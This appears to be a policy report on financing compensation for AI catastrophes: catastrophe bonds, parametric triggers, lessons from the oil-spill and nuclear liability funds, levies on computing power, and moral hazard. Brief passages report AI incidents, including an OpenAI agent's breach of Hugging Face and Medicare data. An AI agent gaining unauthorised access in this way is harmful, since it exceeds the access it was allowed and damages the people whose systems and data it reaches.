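This estimate depends on the expected annual loss of 2 per cent, which is a guess. If investors expected to lose 5 per cent a year, the same formula would give a cost of 25 to 35 per cent, and $50 million would buy at most $200 million of cover. Investors would also worry that an AI disaster could bring down their technology shares at the same time. The article suggests they could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

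As possible triggers, the article considers court awards, total industry losses, and measurable events such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources. It favours a mixture in which a measurable technical failure would move the money into escrow with a third party, and victims would receive it after a court confirmed that the developer was liable. This would secure the money early, but victims would still have to wait for the court.

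Another proposal, for "AI risk bonds", addresses misbehaviour by current AI systems rather than future catastrophes. Again the developer issues the bond and investors' money sits in escrow, but the money goes directly to victims when the trigger is met. The proposal doesn't suggest a size for the bond. Each developer would write its own trigger before selling the bond, on the grounds that nobody can list in advance everything an AI system might do wrong. Independent auditors would assess the trigger and the developer's safety practices.

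Investors seem likely to demand a higher return for a vague trigger, which makes losses hard to predict, but a lower one for a narrow trigger, so they may not penalise every weak trigger as hoped. Suppose investors can earn 4 per cent safely. To match that on average with a bond that has a 5 per cent chance of losing everything, they need a return of about 9.5 per cent. If a narrower trigger cuts that chance to 1 per cent, they need only about 5.1 per cent. A developer could therefore save money by limiting its trigger to events that almost never happen, unless the auditors stopped it.

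Both kinds of bond pay for harm done by a particular developer, but a government may need cash before anyone knows which developer was involved, so neither could replace a sovereign pool. A pool could still copy the escrow arrangement, or sell its own bonds with a trigger its members had written.

### Was it caused by AI?

The hardest part of designing an AI trigger may be defining "caused by AI". Official statements about a cyberattack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November 2026 show how unclear AI's role can be. A few days after the attack, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". On the same day, his office said only that the attack's speed and nature "suggested" the use of AI tools. Martin (2026) notes in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says* that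 Burnham did not explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

It is unclear whether Burnham's statement would have satisfied a policy that required proof of AI involvement. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* warns against treating the government's assessment as a completed forensic finding, which an insurer facing a large claim would probably require.

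Even complete records might not establish whether AI caused a loss. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks that autumn, but found that they exploited known weaknesses and required no abilities that ordinary criminals lacked. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Without it, the same criminals might have attacked a month later, attacked fewer targets or given up. A policy would have to specify which of these differences counts as AI causing the loss.

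Proving the cause is also slow because engineers have to restore the service before they can study the failure in detail, and the most useful records may belong to an AI company that expects to be sued. After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, the public learned within days who was responsible because OpenAI admitted it. A criminal would not have admitted responsibility, and a company facing billions of dollars in claims might not either.

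The policy could lower the standard of proof by requiring only that an expert panel find AI was probably a significant factor, and give the panel 60 days to decide. This would help in cases like the attack on the British department, where the evidence is suggestive but incomplete, but the money would come too late for a government that needs cash in the first two weeks.

### Paying whatever the cause

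A pool could avoid having to establish whether AI caused an event by paying for any severe digital disruption. A ministry has to deliver pensions by hand whether its computers failed because of an AI agent, a human hacker or an engineer's mistake. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC) already classifies events regardless of cause, and it put both CrowdStrike's accidental outage and the criminal attack on Jaguar Land Rover in Category 3.

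Cover for digital disruptions of any cause would cost more than AI-only cover because it would pay out more often. Suppose a country suffers a severe digital disruption once every 20 years on average, and AI causes one in five of them. A $10 million policy for all causes would pay an average of $500,000 a year, compared with $100,000 for a policy limited to AI. The broader policy would probably cost less than five times as much, because insurers usually charge a higher markup for rarer events and would have more past incidents to use in pricing it.

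Many governments might prefer the broader policy anyway, but AI companies would object to paying for disruptions that had nothing to do with them. To avoid delay, the pool could pay the government before investigating the cause, then try to recover the money from an AI company if it was liable.

A trigger that ignores the cause creates a different problem, because it could pay out when governments shut down their own systems. In October 2026 organisations around the world took websites offline after learning of two serious flaws in PHP, software that runs about 70 per cent of websites by one estimate. Security researchers had found the flaws with help from AI models (The Korea Times, *Websites go dark worldwide as AI exposes critical security flaws*, 2026). The Dutch government and London's Metropolitan Police were among those affected. About three weeks later there had been millions of attempted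 attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, and some experts thought the danger had been exaggerated (ITPro, *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*).

A trigger that covered outages regardless of cause might have paid out for these shutdowns, even though the governments chose to make them. Refusing to pay would be unfair if the shutdown was sensible, and would encourage governments to leave vulnerable systems running. A reasonable compromise would be to count a precautionary shutdown as an outage only if an outside security agency had advised it. In this case, the NCSC gave that advice to organisations that could not install the fix.

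The trigger should also measure the service people need, not just whether a website works. After the November attack on the British department, its online services were down for days, but it continued to pay pensions and benefits. Measuring those payments would have shown that the most important service was still running.

A pool would still have to decide which disruptions belong to the same event. The CMC treated the attacks on M&S and Co-op as one event because they happened close together, used similar methods and probably had the same attacker. It left out an attack on the retailer Harrods because too little was known about it (Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event*). Judging events this way would require the kind of investigation that the pool had tried to avoid. The pool could more simply add up all severe disruption within a fixed period, such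 as 72 hours, even if some of it turned out to be unrelated.

Some AI catastrophes would not disrupt digital services. If someone used AI to create a dangerous virus, hospitals could be overwhelmed while every computer worked normally. Epidemic cover would suit that case better, and its payout would not need to depend on whether AI was involved either.

### The candidates compared

These ratings are rough judgements based on the precedents and on how each trigger would work for a government that needs emergency cash.

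| Trigger | Independent | Quick | Close to the loss | Hard to manipulate | Possible to price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of an AI provider's outage | Good | Good | Poor | Good | Fair |
| Suspension or rollback of a model | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Poor |
| Total claims or court awards | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor |
| Expert estimate of economic loss | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair |
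| Deaths or disruption, with a finding that AI was the cause | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor |
| Declaration by an international authority | Fair | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor |
| Severe disruption of an essential service, whatever the cause | Good | Good | Fair | Fair | Fair |

Deaths can be a good measure of harm, but waiting for them delayed payment from the pandemic facility. Requiring a finding about AI's role as well would delay payment further. Disruption of an essential service is not rated poor on any criterion and can be measured faster than experts can estimate the loss, so it looks like the best trigger to start with for emergency cash.

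### Two triggers in practice

Two hypothetical policies can each pay a government up to $10 million. The first covers disruption from any cause. It pays $3 million if card and bank payments in the country stay below half their usual volume for 24 hours, $6 million after 48 hours and $10 million after 72. The second pays the full $10 million if experts find that an AI system caused an incident and that the incident cost the pool's members more than $100 million in total.

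Neither policy would have paid for the Hugging Face breach. The first would not have applied because the attack did not stop any country's payments. Under the second, OpenAI's admission would have helped establish the cause, but there is no sign that any group of countries lost $100 million. Not paying would have been the right result, since no government needed emergency cash. A policy triggered by an AI system gaining unauthorised access might well have paid.

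Suppose four small countries use the same company to process payments. At 8 a.m. on 1 March, a faulty update to the company's AI system stops nearly all card and bank payments in all four. Service returns 60 hours later, at 8 p.m. on 3 March. The four economies lose a total of $400 million.

The disruption policy's first threshold is met on the morning of 2 March and its second a day later. If the pool pays as fast as CCRIF, each government has $6 million by 17 March. Under the other policy, each government receives $10 million in early September if the loss estimate takes eight weeks, as it did for Jaguar Land Rover, and finding the cause takes six months.

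Small changes to the story give very different results:

| What happens | Disruption policy | Loss-and-cause policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI update stops payments for 60 hours; loss of $400 million | $6 million in March | $10 million in September |
| The AI update stops payments for 20 hours; loss of $150 million | Nothing | $10 million in September |
| A damaged cable stops payments for 60 hours; loss of $400 million | $6 million in March | Nothing |
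| Payments continue, but the AI system sends many to the wrong accounts; loss of $200 million | Nothing | $10 million in September |

A pool could combine the policies by paying for the disruption first and adding money if the experts later confirmed a large loss. In the original story, each government might receive $6 million in March and the remaining $4 million in September. The second payment would not have to require that AI caused the loss, although dropping that condition would raise the premium.

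The misdirected payments are harder to cover. Shops and banks appear to be working, so an outside monitor may notice nothing until customers complain. No quick measurement would capture that loss reliably, and the governments would need savings or credit until the experts had finished measuring it.

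## What do the nuclear and oil-spill funds offer that sovereign pools do not?

The treaty funds for oil spills and nuclear accidents compensate the people and businesses that suffered losses, including those in other countries, after each loss has been assessed. A sovereign risk pool would pay nothing to customers whose payments an AI system had sent to the wrong accounts, even though they know how much money they are missing.

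The funds also differ from the pools in who pays. Nobody causes a hurricane, so the storm pools can raise money only from their members and donors. Oil spills come from ships and nuclear accidents come from reactors, so governments can make those industries pay for much of the damage.

| | Sovereign risk pools | Oil-spill funds | Nuclear funds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the money | Finance ministries | Anyone with a valid claim, including governments | Anyone with a valid claim |
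| What they cover | A measured event | Tanker spills that damage a member state | Accidents at a nuclear site in a member state |
| Who pays | Members and donors | Shipowners, then companies that receive oil | The site's operator, then its state, then all members |
| Size of the payment | Set by a formula | The assessed loss, up to a limit | The assessed loss, up to a limit |
| Speed | 14 days in the Caribbean | Months to more than ten years | Untested |

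### Who pays for an oil spill

Two international funds in London, the 1992 Fund and the Supplementary Fund, compensate victims of tanker spills. They and their predecessor have handled more than 150 incidents in over 45 years, according to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

The shipowner pays first, even if it did nothing wrong. In return, the treaty caps the shipowner's liability according to the size of the ship. UK P&I Club (2026), a mutual insurer of shipowners, sets out the limits in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of account defined by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). One SDR was worth about £1.02 in December 2025.

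| Source of money | Total available once it is added | In pounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipowner and its insurer | Up to 89.77 million SDR | £92 million |
| 1992 Fund | 203 million SDR | £208 million |
| Supplementary Fund | 750 million SDR | £767 million |

The 1992 Fund gets its money from companies that receive oil, not from those that ship it. Any company or public body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil a year by sea in a member state pays a fixed amount per tonne (IOPC Funds, 2025). The yearly levy covers running costs and smaller claims. For 2025 it came to £8 million, or about half a penny per tonne.

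After a large spill, the oil-spill fund bills companies separately, based on how much oil each received in the year before the accident. It returns any money it doesn't need. After the Erika spill of 1999, contributors paid £118 million and got £51.2 million back.

A fund that charges its contributors after a disaster can pay for it without first saving for decades. This works for oil spills because one spill rarely weakens the whole industry. An AI catastrophe might ruin several of the companies meant to pay for it, so an AI fund would be safer if it charged large business users as well as developers.

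IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026) lists 122 member states in the 1992 Fund and 33 in the Supplementary Fund as of January 2026. The United States attends only as an observer, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The system works without them because it covers damage in a member state wherever the ship comes from. This is encouraging for countries that want protection from American or Chinese AI models but cannot persuade either government to join a treaty.

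### Nearly 12 years to settle one spill

On 7 December 2007 a crane barge hit the tanker Hebei Spirit, which was at anchor off South Korea. About 10,900 tonnes of crude oil escaped and polluted the west coast. The case produced 127,483 claims, which IOPC Funds (2020) follows to their end:

| | Billion won | Million pounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amount claimed | 4,227 | 2,844 |
| First court award, January 2013 | 738 | 497 |
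| Final awards, after objections | 432.9 | 291 |
| Available under the treaties, and paid | 321.6 | 216 |

The insurer and the 1992 Fund assessed the claims, but claimants could also go to court. The first judgment drew about 150,000 objections. In the end, the courts accepted 59,597 claims and rejected 67,886. The last proceedings finished in November 2019. The treaty money covered 74 per cent of the final awards.

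Most victims would have had to wait years for even that much, but the Korean parliament passed a special law within four months of the spill. The law let the government pay claimants the full assessed amount, take over their claims and collect from the insurer and the fund later. The awards exceeded the treaty money by about 111 billion won before interest, and the government had to bear most of that shortfall.

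The barge's operator limited its liability to 5.6 billion won, or £3.8 million. The tanker's owner had to pay far more, although its ship had been at anchor. This seems unfair, but it spared fishers and hotel owners from working out which company to sue. The oil receivers could easily afford their part, since the three levies for the spill came to less than nine pence per tonne.

The money available can fall far short of the losses. After the tanker Prestige sank off Spain in 2002, the Spanish Supreme Court awarded €1,439 million, but the treaties provided only €171.5 million. IOPC Funds (2022) puts the payment to claimants in the Spanish case at 15.22 per cent of their losses. The award included €554 million for moral damage and harm to the environment itself, which the 1992 Fund does not cover. An AI fund with a similar rule might pay nothing for the distress of patients whose medical records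 had leaked.

The oil-spill funds pay faster after smaller spills. About 400 tonnes of oil leaked from the Marine Honour in Singapore in June 2024. By the end of September 2025, the 1992 Fund had paid S$26.9 million of the S$72.5 million claimed (Malay Mail, 2025). The Singapore government filed claims for its response costs, so treasuries can benefit from these funds too. But 15 months is too long for a government that needs emergency cash.

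### Three layers of nuclear compensation

Two linked treaties cover nuclear accidents in much of western Europe. The Paris Convention of 1960 makes the operator of a nuclear site liable without proof of fault, and the Brussels Convention of 1963 adds public money. Governments agreed in 2004 to raise the amounts. The *Protocol To Amend The Convention Supplementary To The Convention On Third Party* (2004) sets the layers for each accident:

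| Who pays | Amount | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The operator, through insurance or other security | At least €700 million | €700 million |
| The state where the site is located | €500 million | €1.2 billion |
| All member states jointly | €300 million | €1.5 billion |

Each member's share of the joint layer depends 35 per cent on the size of its economy and 65 per cent on the heat output of its reactors, called thermal power. A country with 20 per cent of the group's GDP and 10 per cent of its reactor power would pay:

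€300 million × (0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.10) = €40.5 million

A country with 5 per cent of the members' combined GDP and no reactors would pay €5.25 million. The formula therefore bases contributions mainly on the risk each country creates, but also on its ability to pay.

Victims have the same rights in every member state. For deaths and injuries, the public money covers claims made within 30 years, because cancers can take decades to appear. For other damage the limit is normally ten years.

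The text names 13 governments, including Britain, France and Germany. They took almost 18 years to bring the higher amounts into force, on 1 January 2022, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. Other treaty funds have been just as slow. A 2010 convention would create a fund for spills of chemicals and other hazardous cargo, and the oil funds' director now expects that fund to start in 2027. African Risk Capacity sold policies before its treaty entered into force. That would be harder for a compensation fund, which needs national laws that make companies liable and require them to contribute.

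### A worldwide nuclear fund

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation is open to countries on every continent. Governments adopted it in Vienna in September 1997, and it came into force in 2015. It has 12 members, including Canada, India, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The country where the nuclear site is located must first provide at least 300 million SDR. If that is not enough, all the members contribute to a shared fund. The treaty text, which Britain published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (2025), calculates the contributions in two steps:

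1. Each country owes 300 SDR for every megawatt of its reactors' thermal power.
2. The members add 10 per cent to the total and divide this extra amount according to the scale that the United Nations uses to share out its own budget.

If the members' reactors had a combined thermal power of 500,000 megawatts, the first step would raise 150 million SDR and the second another 15 million, for a fund of 165 million SDR, or about £169 million. A cap on each country's share could lower this somewhat. Even with the host state's 300 million SDR, the total would be well below the €1.5 billion available under the Brussels Convention.

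Half of the shared fund can pay victims anywhere in the member states. The other half is reserved for victims outside the country where the accident began whom the first half has not paid in full. In the example, 82.5 million SDR would be reserved for foreign victims. The rule does not apply if the host country has guaranteed at least 600 million SDR without discrimination.

With a similar rule for AI, American claims after a failure could not use up all the money before Jamaican shops were paid.

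In January 2026, the fund's members adopted an amendment that exempts countries without reactors from contributing. It will take effect only when all 12 members have ratified it. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026) estimates that the two current members without reactors, Benin and Montenegro, would together save about £4,000 per accident. The sum is trivial, but the department hopes that removing it will encourage other countries to join. An AI treaty could likewise let countries with no AI industry join for free.

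Neither the joint Brussels layer nor this shared fund appears ever to have paid a claim. The two accidents large enough to need them, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011, happened in countries outside the treaties at the time. Neither fund holds a reserve; governments promise to pay after an accident, and nobody knows how quickly they would. The oil funds are therefore much better evidence that an international compensation scheme can work, though for far smaller losses than an AI catastrophe might cause. Even the full €1.5 billion of nuclear cover would pay for only about 2 per cent of a disaster that caused $100 billion of damage.

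### Tran's case for layers

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), Ha-Chi Tran of the London School of Economics examines how such schemes might apply to AI. Tran sorts risks by complexity and by how quickly someone must respond. A chatbot's financial mistake is fairly simple and needs a quick response, while damage to a society's shared knowledge is complex and slow. AI can cause both, so Tran doubts that any single scheme would suit all its harms.

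Tran draws on several precedents. During the COVID-19 pandemic, an international programme compensated people injured by certain vaccines without requiring proof of fault. It reached countries with weak courts and allowed manufacturers to supply vaccines without first settling their liability in each country. In financial crises, the IMF lets governments act together quickly. Nuclear law combines private insurance, national funds and money from several states.

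The vaccine programme seems the most useful of these for individual victims. The IMF is a weaker parallel because it mostly makes loans to governments rather than paying compensation.

Tran concludes that AI will probably need a layered system of strict liability, pooled compensation and international risk-sharing, but deliberately proposes no institution. The reasons are political as well as technical. Rich and poor countries have very different stakes in AI, and rivalry between the United States and China makes a binding agreement unlikely. Tran also worries that public cover would protect private profits.

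Tran points out that compulsory insurance on the scale of the Paris Convention could exclude countries with little capital or a weak insurance market. The oil funds, which Tran does not discuss, offer a way round this obstacle. A poor country can join the 1992 Fund without buying insurance, and if no company there receives enough oil, nobody in the country has to contribute.

Other proposals for AI have different aims. They include CSIS's national backstop, the developer-owned insurer that Trout and colleagues suggest, and the developers' bonds described in AI Frontiers. Tran also cites a November 2025 Financial Times article in which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio called for governments to make AI companies buy nuclear-style insurance. None of these proposals follows the Caribbean or African model.

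### Who is the operator of an AI model?

Nuclear law depends on *channelling*, which directs all claims to one party, the operator. The operator of a power station is easy to identify because one company holds the licence. In Tran's example of how much harder this would be for AI, a firm in South-East Asia builds a medical chatbot on a model that an American company has released for anyone to use, and the chatbot gives patients false information. The firm, the American company and perhaps a clinic that recommended the chatbot could each be the operator.

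Making the developer responsible would give victims the best chance of being paid in full. But the developer may not know that the chatbot exists, and the firm may have changed the model or removed its safeguards. The firm knows how patients use the chatbot, but it may have too little money to compensate them. Tran thinks the problem is almost impossible to solve in practice.

The nuclear rules hold the operator of a reactor liable, not the company that designed it. Copying them word for word for AI could have the odd result that a hospital is liable for the model it uses, while the model's developer owes the victims nothing.

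The oil system suggests a more practical rule. The party running the AI system when it caused the harm would pay first, up to an insured limit, and a fund financed by developers and large users would pay the rest. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI was running its own agent, so it would clearly pay first. In Tran's example, the chatbot firm would pay first, and the fund would protect patients if the firm went bankrupt.

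Holding only one party liable can let another party that was careless escape liability. Germany and Austria raised this objection when governments were drafting the Paris Convention. Letting whoever pays the victims recover money from others at fault partly addresses it, but the Hebei Spirit case shows that this may bring in very little.

Some operators will also be uninsured or hide their identity. The oil funds already face this problem with the "dark fleet", a growing number of unsafe and often uninsured tankers. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* records a concern from a November 2025 meeting that if such a tanker causes a spill, the 1992 Fund may have to pay the shipowner's share too. An AI fund would face the same risk with models that anyone can download and run anonymously, and companies that obey the rules would pay for harm caused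 by those that don't.

### One incident or hundreds?

The worldwide nuclear treaty defines an incident as one or more occurrences "having the same origin" that cause nuclear damage. It also counts a grave and imminent threat of such damage, but then covers only the cost of preventing it. Covering prevention would be valuable for AI, because a government could recover the cost of disconnecting a dangerous system before it did any harm.

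The words "having the same origin" are harder to apply. Suppose a flaw in a foundation model causes €10 million of damage at each of 300 hospitals over six months, for a total of €3 billion. If this counts as one incident, a fund with the Brussels limits would have €1.5 billion, and each victim would receive half of their loss. If it counts as 300 incidents, each falls within the operator's €700 million layer, so the operator owes the full €3 billion and the public layers pay nothing. Victims would then recover their full loss if the operator could pay, but much less than half if it couldn't.

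A treaty could set a simple rule in advance, such as counting all damage from one version of a model within 12 months as one incident. Lawyers would still argue about borderline cases. In 2025, after more than 45 years of compensation for oil spills, IOPC Funds issued updated guidance on what counts as a "ship".

Under the nuclear treaty, the courts of the country where an accident happens normally hear all the claims. That rule would be hard to apply to an AI failure involving a developer in California, a data centre in Ireland and patients in Ghana. It would make more sense for an AI fund to follow the oil funds and start from where the damage occurred, since victims could then claim at home.

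### Proving that AI caused the loss

Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless, but must still prove what caused the loss. Oil and radiation leave physical traces that an expert can test, whereas an AI system's mistake may leave only computer records, which the operator controls.

Tran describes legal reforms that would partly reverse the burden of proof. The victim would show that the AI system was a likely cause, and the company would have to prove that it wasn't. For example, if a bank's AI system misdirected payments from 3 to 5 March, a fund could assume that the fault caused every wrong payment from that bank on those days unless there was evidence of another cause in the records. The fund could then settle thousands of claims without investigating each one.

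That would not work for harm that also happens without AI. Suppose a group of hospitals normally makes 1,000 serious diagnostic errors a year, and a faulty model raises the number to 1,200. The model caused 200 of them, but nobody can tell which. A court that required each patient to show that the model was probably to blame might reject all 1,200 claims, because the chance for any one patient is one in six. A fund could instead pay every patient a sixth of their loss. The total would be about right, although 1,000 people would receive money for errors the model did not cause.

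The investigation would take time under any of these rules. A government could pay victims first and claim the money back, as South Korea did. A poorer country might use a payout from a sovereign pool to pay them, and the treaty fund would repay the government once it had accepted the claims. But the fund might reject many of them. In the Hebei Spirit case the courts rejected more than half of the claims, so a government that had paid every claimant without checking would have lost a lot of money.

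## Who would join and pay, and would cover make them less careful?

An AI pool or fund could charge the states that might suffer a loss, or the states and companies that might cause one. The storm pools charge a *risk-based premium*, which depends on how much each member is likely to lose. The nuclear funds instead use a *levy* on the activity that creates the risk, billing countries according to their reactors.

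The choice between a premium and a levy matters more for AI than for storms. If Jamaica pays a premium for AI cover, it pays for a risk that foreign companies largely create. A levy would cost Jamaica very little, but the countries that would pay most of it would have to agree.

### Sharing out a $10 billion bill

Suppose that an AI compensation fund needs $10 billion after an accident and adapts the worldwide nuclear fund's method. It divides 90 per cent of the bill by each state's share of frontier computing power, meaning the chips that train and run the most advanced models. It divides the other 10 per cent by the United Nations budget scale:

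payment = $10 billion × (0.9 × share of computing power + 0.1 × share of UN scale)

| State | Share of computing power | Share of UN scale | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading AI state | 60% | 22% | $5.62 billion |
| Medium-sized AI state | 5% | 3% | $480 million |
| Small importing state | 0% | 0.5% | $5 million |

These shares are illustrative, not estimates for real countries.

The small state would owe its $5 million only after an accident. If it instead bought $10 million of emergency cover against a disruption expected once in 20 years, at one and a half times the average annual payout, it would pay $750,000 a year. Its payments would total more than $5 million within seven years, but the cover would provide cash faster.

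Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. An AI developer that doubled its safety testing would save nothing on a levy based only on its chips. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes the same weakness in American nuclear fees, which were calculated by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by fixed amounts. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant, but not by running it more safely.

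### Who counts the chips?

Trout would measure *effective compute*, which is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for how efficient the developer's methods are. A government agency would estimate that factor. This could work within one country, but under a treaty the leading state's own agency would help decide how much that state owed. Other members would probably insist on international inspectors.

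Even counting chips would cause disputes, because companies rent them abroad. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres that Chinese entities can rent, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If a Chinese company trained a model on rented chips in Malaysia, the pool would charge Malaysia if it counted chips by location, or China if it counted them by user. A country under such restrictions would also be reluctant to tell inspectors how many chips it had and where they were.

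A fund could avoid some of these disputes by charging developers directly. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when one company causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the others cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on a risk score, which might be based on its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. If a company owed $30 billion and could pay only $12 billion, its competitors would together owe $18 billion, and one with half of their combined risk score would pay $9 billion.

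Charging AI developers directly puts the cost on the companies that decide how much to spend on safety. It also spares finance ministries from defending a multibillion-dollar payment for a private company's accident. But a treaty binds states rather than companies, so each government would have to pass a law to collect the money. Each government should also guarantee its developers' share, because a disaster might bankrupt several of them.

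### Three parties that might take less care

Insurance could make AI accidents more frequent, unlike hurricanes, because developers decide how much to test their models and when to release them.

Suppose a developer worth $50 billion causes $30 billion of damage. Without a fund, it owes the full amount. If a fund pays the first $10 billion, the developer saves that amount and has less reason to prevent the accident. But if the damage is $200 billion, the developer can lose only its $50 billion, with or without a fund. Friedman therefore argues that moral hazard already exists, since companies can ignore any damage beyond what they can pay.

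The developer's home state might also become less careful. It gains tax revenue, jobs and military advantages from AI, while a fund would spread the cost of accidents among all members. Tran warns that public cover could lead to a "race to the bottom" in AI regulation. For damage abroad, however, a levy could make the state more careful. A leading state now owes foreign victims nothing, but in the example above it would pay 56 cents of every dollar, which would give it a financial reason to regulate its developers.

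Even without a fund, governments may rescue developers through bailouts, emergency services, cheap loans or government contracts. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, calls the resulting carelessness "charity hazard". Trout thinks the risk is growing because American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to the economy and national security.

Cover could also make the insured states less careful. A trigger based on disrupted services creates more moral hazard than a storm trigger, because a finance minister can influence whether the country's payment system stays down for 24 hours but not a hurricane's wind speed. A government with AI cover might stop maintaining its paper procedures or connect every ministry to the same model. The danger is small while the cover is small, since a state that receives $10 million after a $100 million loss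 still has a strong reason to avoid the loss.

### Private profits and public losses

Many people would object to public cover even if it did not make developers careless. Tran argues that private companies drive AI development for profit, and that their products are not clearly a public good the way vaccines are. If governments pay for accidents, taxpayers bear the losses while shareholders keep the gains. Tran finds few scholars who want governments to underwrite such schemes entirely, except where the state helps develop or run the AI systems.

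The objection is even stronger across borders. A taxpayer in Malawi would help pay for the mistakes of some of the world's richest companies. Similar disputes arose over nuclear power, when countries with few or no reactors asked why they should pay for larger and riskier industries elsewhere.

One answer is to share the profits too. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, discuss a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise to give away profits above a set level, such as 1 per cent of global economic output. They think companies are more likely to agree before earning such profits. But 1 per cent of global output is more than $1 trillion a year, so at that threshold the clause would raise nothing for now.

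A government can also demand something in return for its cover, and Trout and colleagues suggest security requirements, more transparency and premiums. They report that the American nuclear scheme, with about $500 million of private cover and $13 billion from the industry, has earned the government a modest profit. That profit is limited reassurance, because no American reactor accident has yet been large enough to draw on the government's cover.

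### Making developers pay first

The simplest remedy is a large deductible. In Friedman's main version, the fund pays nothing until the responsible company can pay no more. This preserves the company's reason to be careful, but could destroy it when its engineers are needed to stop further harm. Its staff and technology might also go to a less careful competitor. Friedman therefore considers having the fund pay above a fixed threshold instead, as a loan the company must repay over time.

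Recovery of this kind works only if the company survives and has enough income. A large company might manage to repay $10 billion over 20 years, but a start-up that had released a dangerous model probably could not.

Under Trout's 2024 proposal, any company training a model above a set level of effective compute would pay a fee for each training run, before any accident. If experts estimated a 1-in-1,000 chance that a run would lead to a $100 billion disaster, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. A precaution that halved the risk would cut the fee by $50 million.

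To estimate the risk, the government would survey independent experts and the developers using the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each person gives an estimate and predicts how others will answer. An answer earns a reward if it is more common than the group predicted. For example, if people expected 10 per cent of the group to call a disaster likely and 25 per cent did, those who gave that answer would be rewarded. People who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do, so an honest answer usually has the best chance of exceeding the group's prediction.

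Developers would still have a reason to understate the danger. Trout would leave out a company's own answers when calculating its fee, make sure that most respondents had no financial interest, and fine anyone who colluded. These safeguards are sensible, but the method rewards honesty rather than accuracy, so if all the experts misjudge a new kind of AI system, their honest answers will produce the wrong fee. Trout accepts that the method needs more testing.

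The fees would also help pay for safety research. Companies would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more to projects with many separate contributors. This favours research that the whole industry can use, which a single company has little reason to fund.

### Do insurance conditions reduce risk?

The evidence on whether cover makes the insured less careful is mixed, and most of the useful evidence comes from nuclear power. American reactor operators already had liability insurance when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. Their insurer monitored them, according to Trout's 2025 paper, but nobody can say how many accidents the monitoring prevented.

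After the accident, the operators set up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and a jointly owned insurer. Operators had to join the institute before they could buy the insurer's policies, and its inspection results later influenced their premiums. The institute also helped force out a plant owner's chief executive by passing damaging information to the federal regulator. Trout regards this as an unusually effective case of an industry policing itself.

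This history counts against relying on shared liability alone. In 1975 Congress made the operators responsible for each other's largest losses, but they would have to pay only after an accident. The operators did not create an effective inspection system until four years later, after a reactor had melted down. Billing AI developers only after a disaster might therefore have little effect on their behaviour, so an AI fund should collect at least some of the money in advance.

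Insurance was also not the only cause of what followed, because the federal regulator could revoke an operator's licence and operators feared stricter rules. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, likewise says that insurers can support regulation but not fully replace it. For AI, the 2025 paper recommends compulsory catastrophe cover from one specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research.

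### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two leading AI states, are discussing how to warn each other about AI incidents, but the published accounts of their talks mention no plan to compensate anyone. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for incidents and a wider dialogue that would meet by November.

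The September agreement left important details open. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor asking whether an "incident" could mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a threshold for telling each other. An AI fund would need similar reports, and Australia's 84-day wait to learn of OpenAI's breach suggests voluntary reporting is not enough.

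Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne). China also reported a promise of closer cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled on the day of the meeting, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The leaders are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

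Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes Trump's promise to oppose "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A compensation fund need not regulate AI, but his administration would probably see a levy with safety conditions as regulation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that even an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

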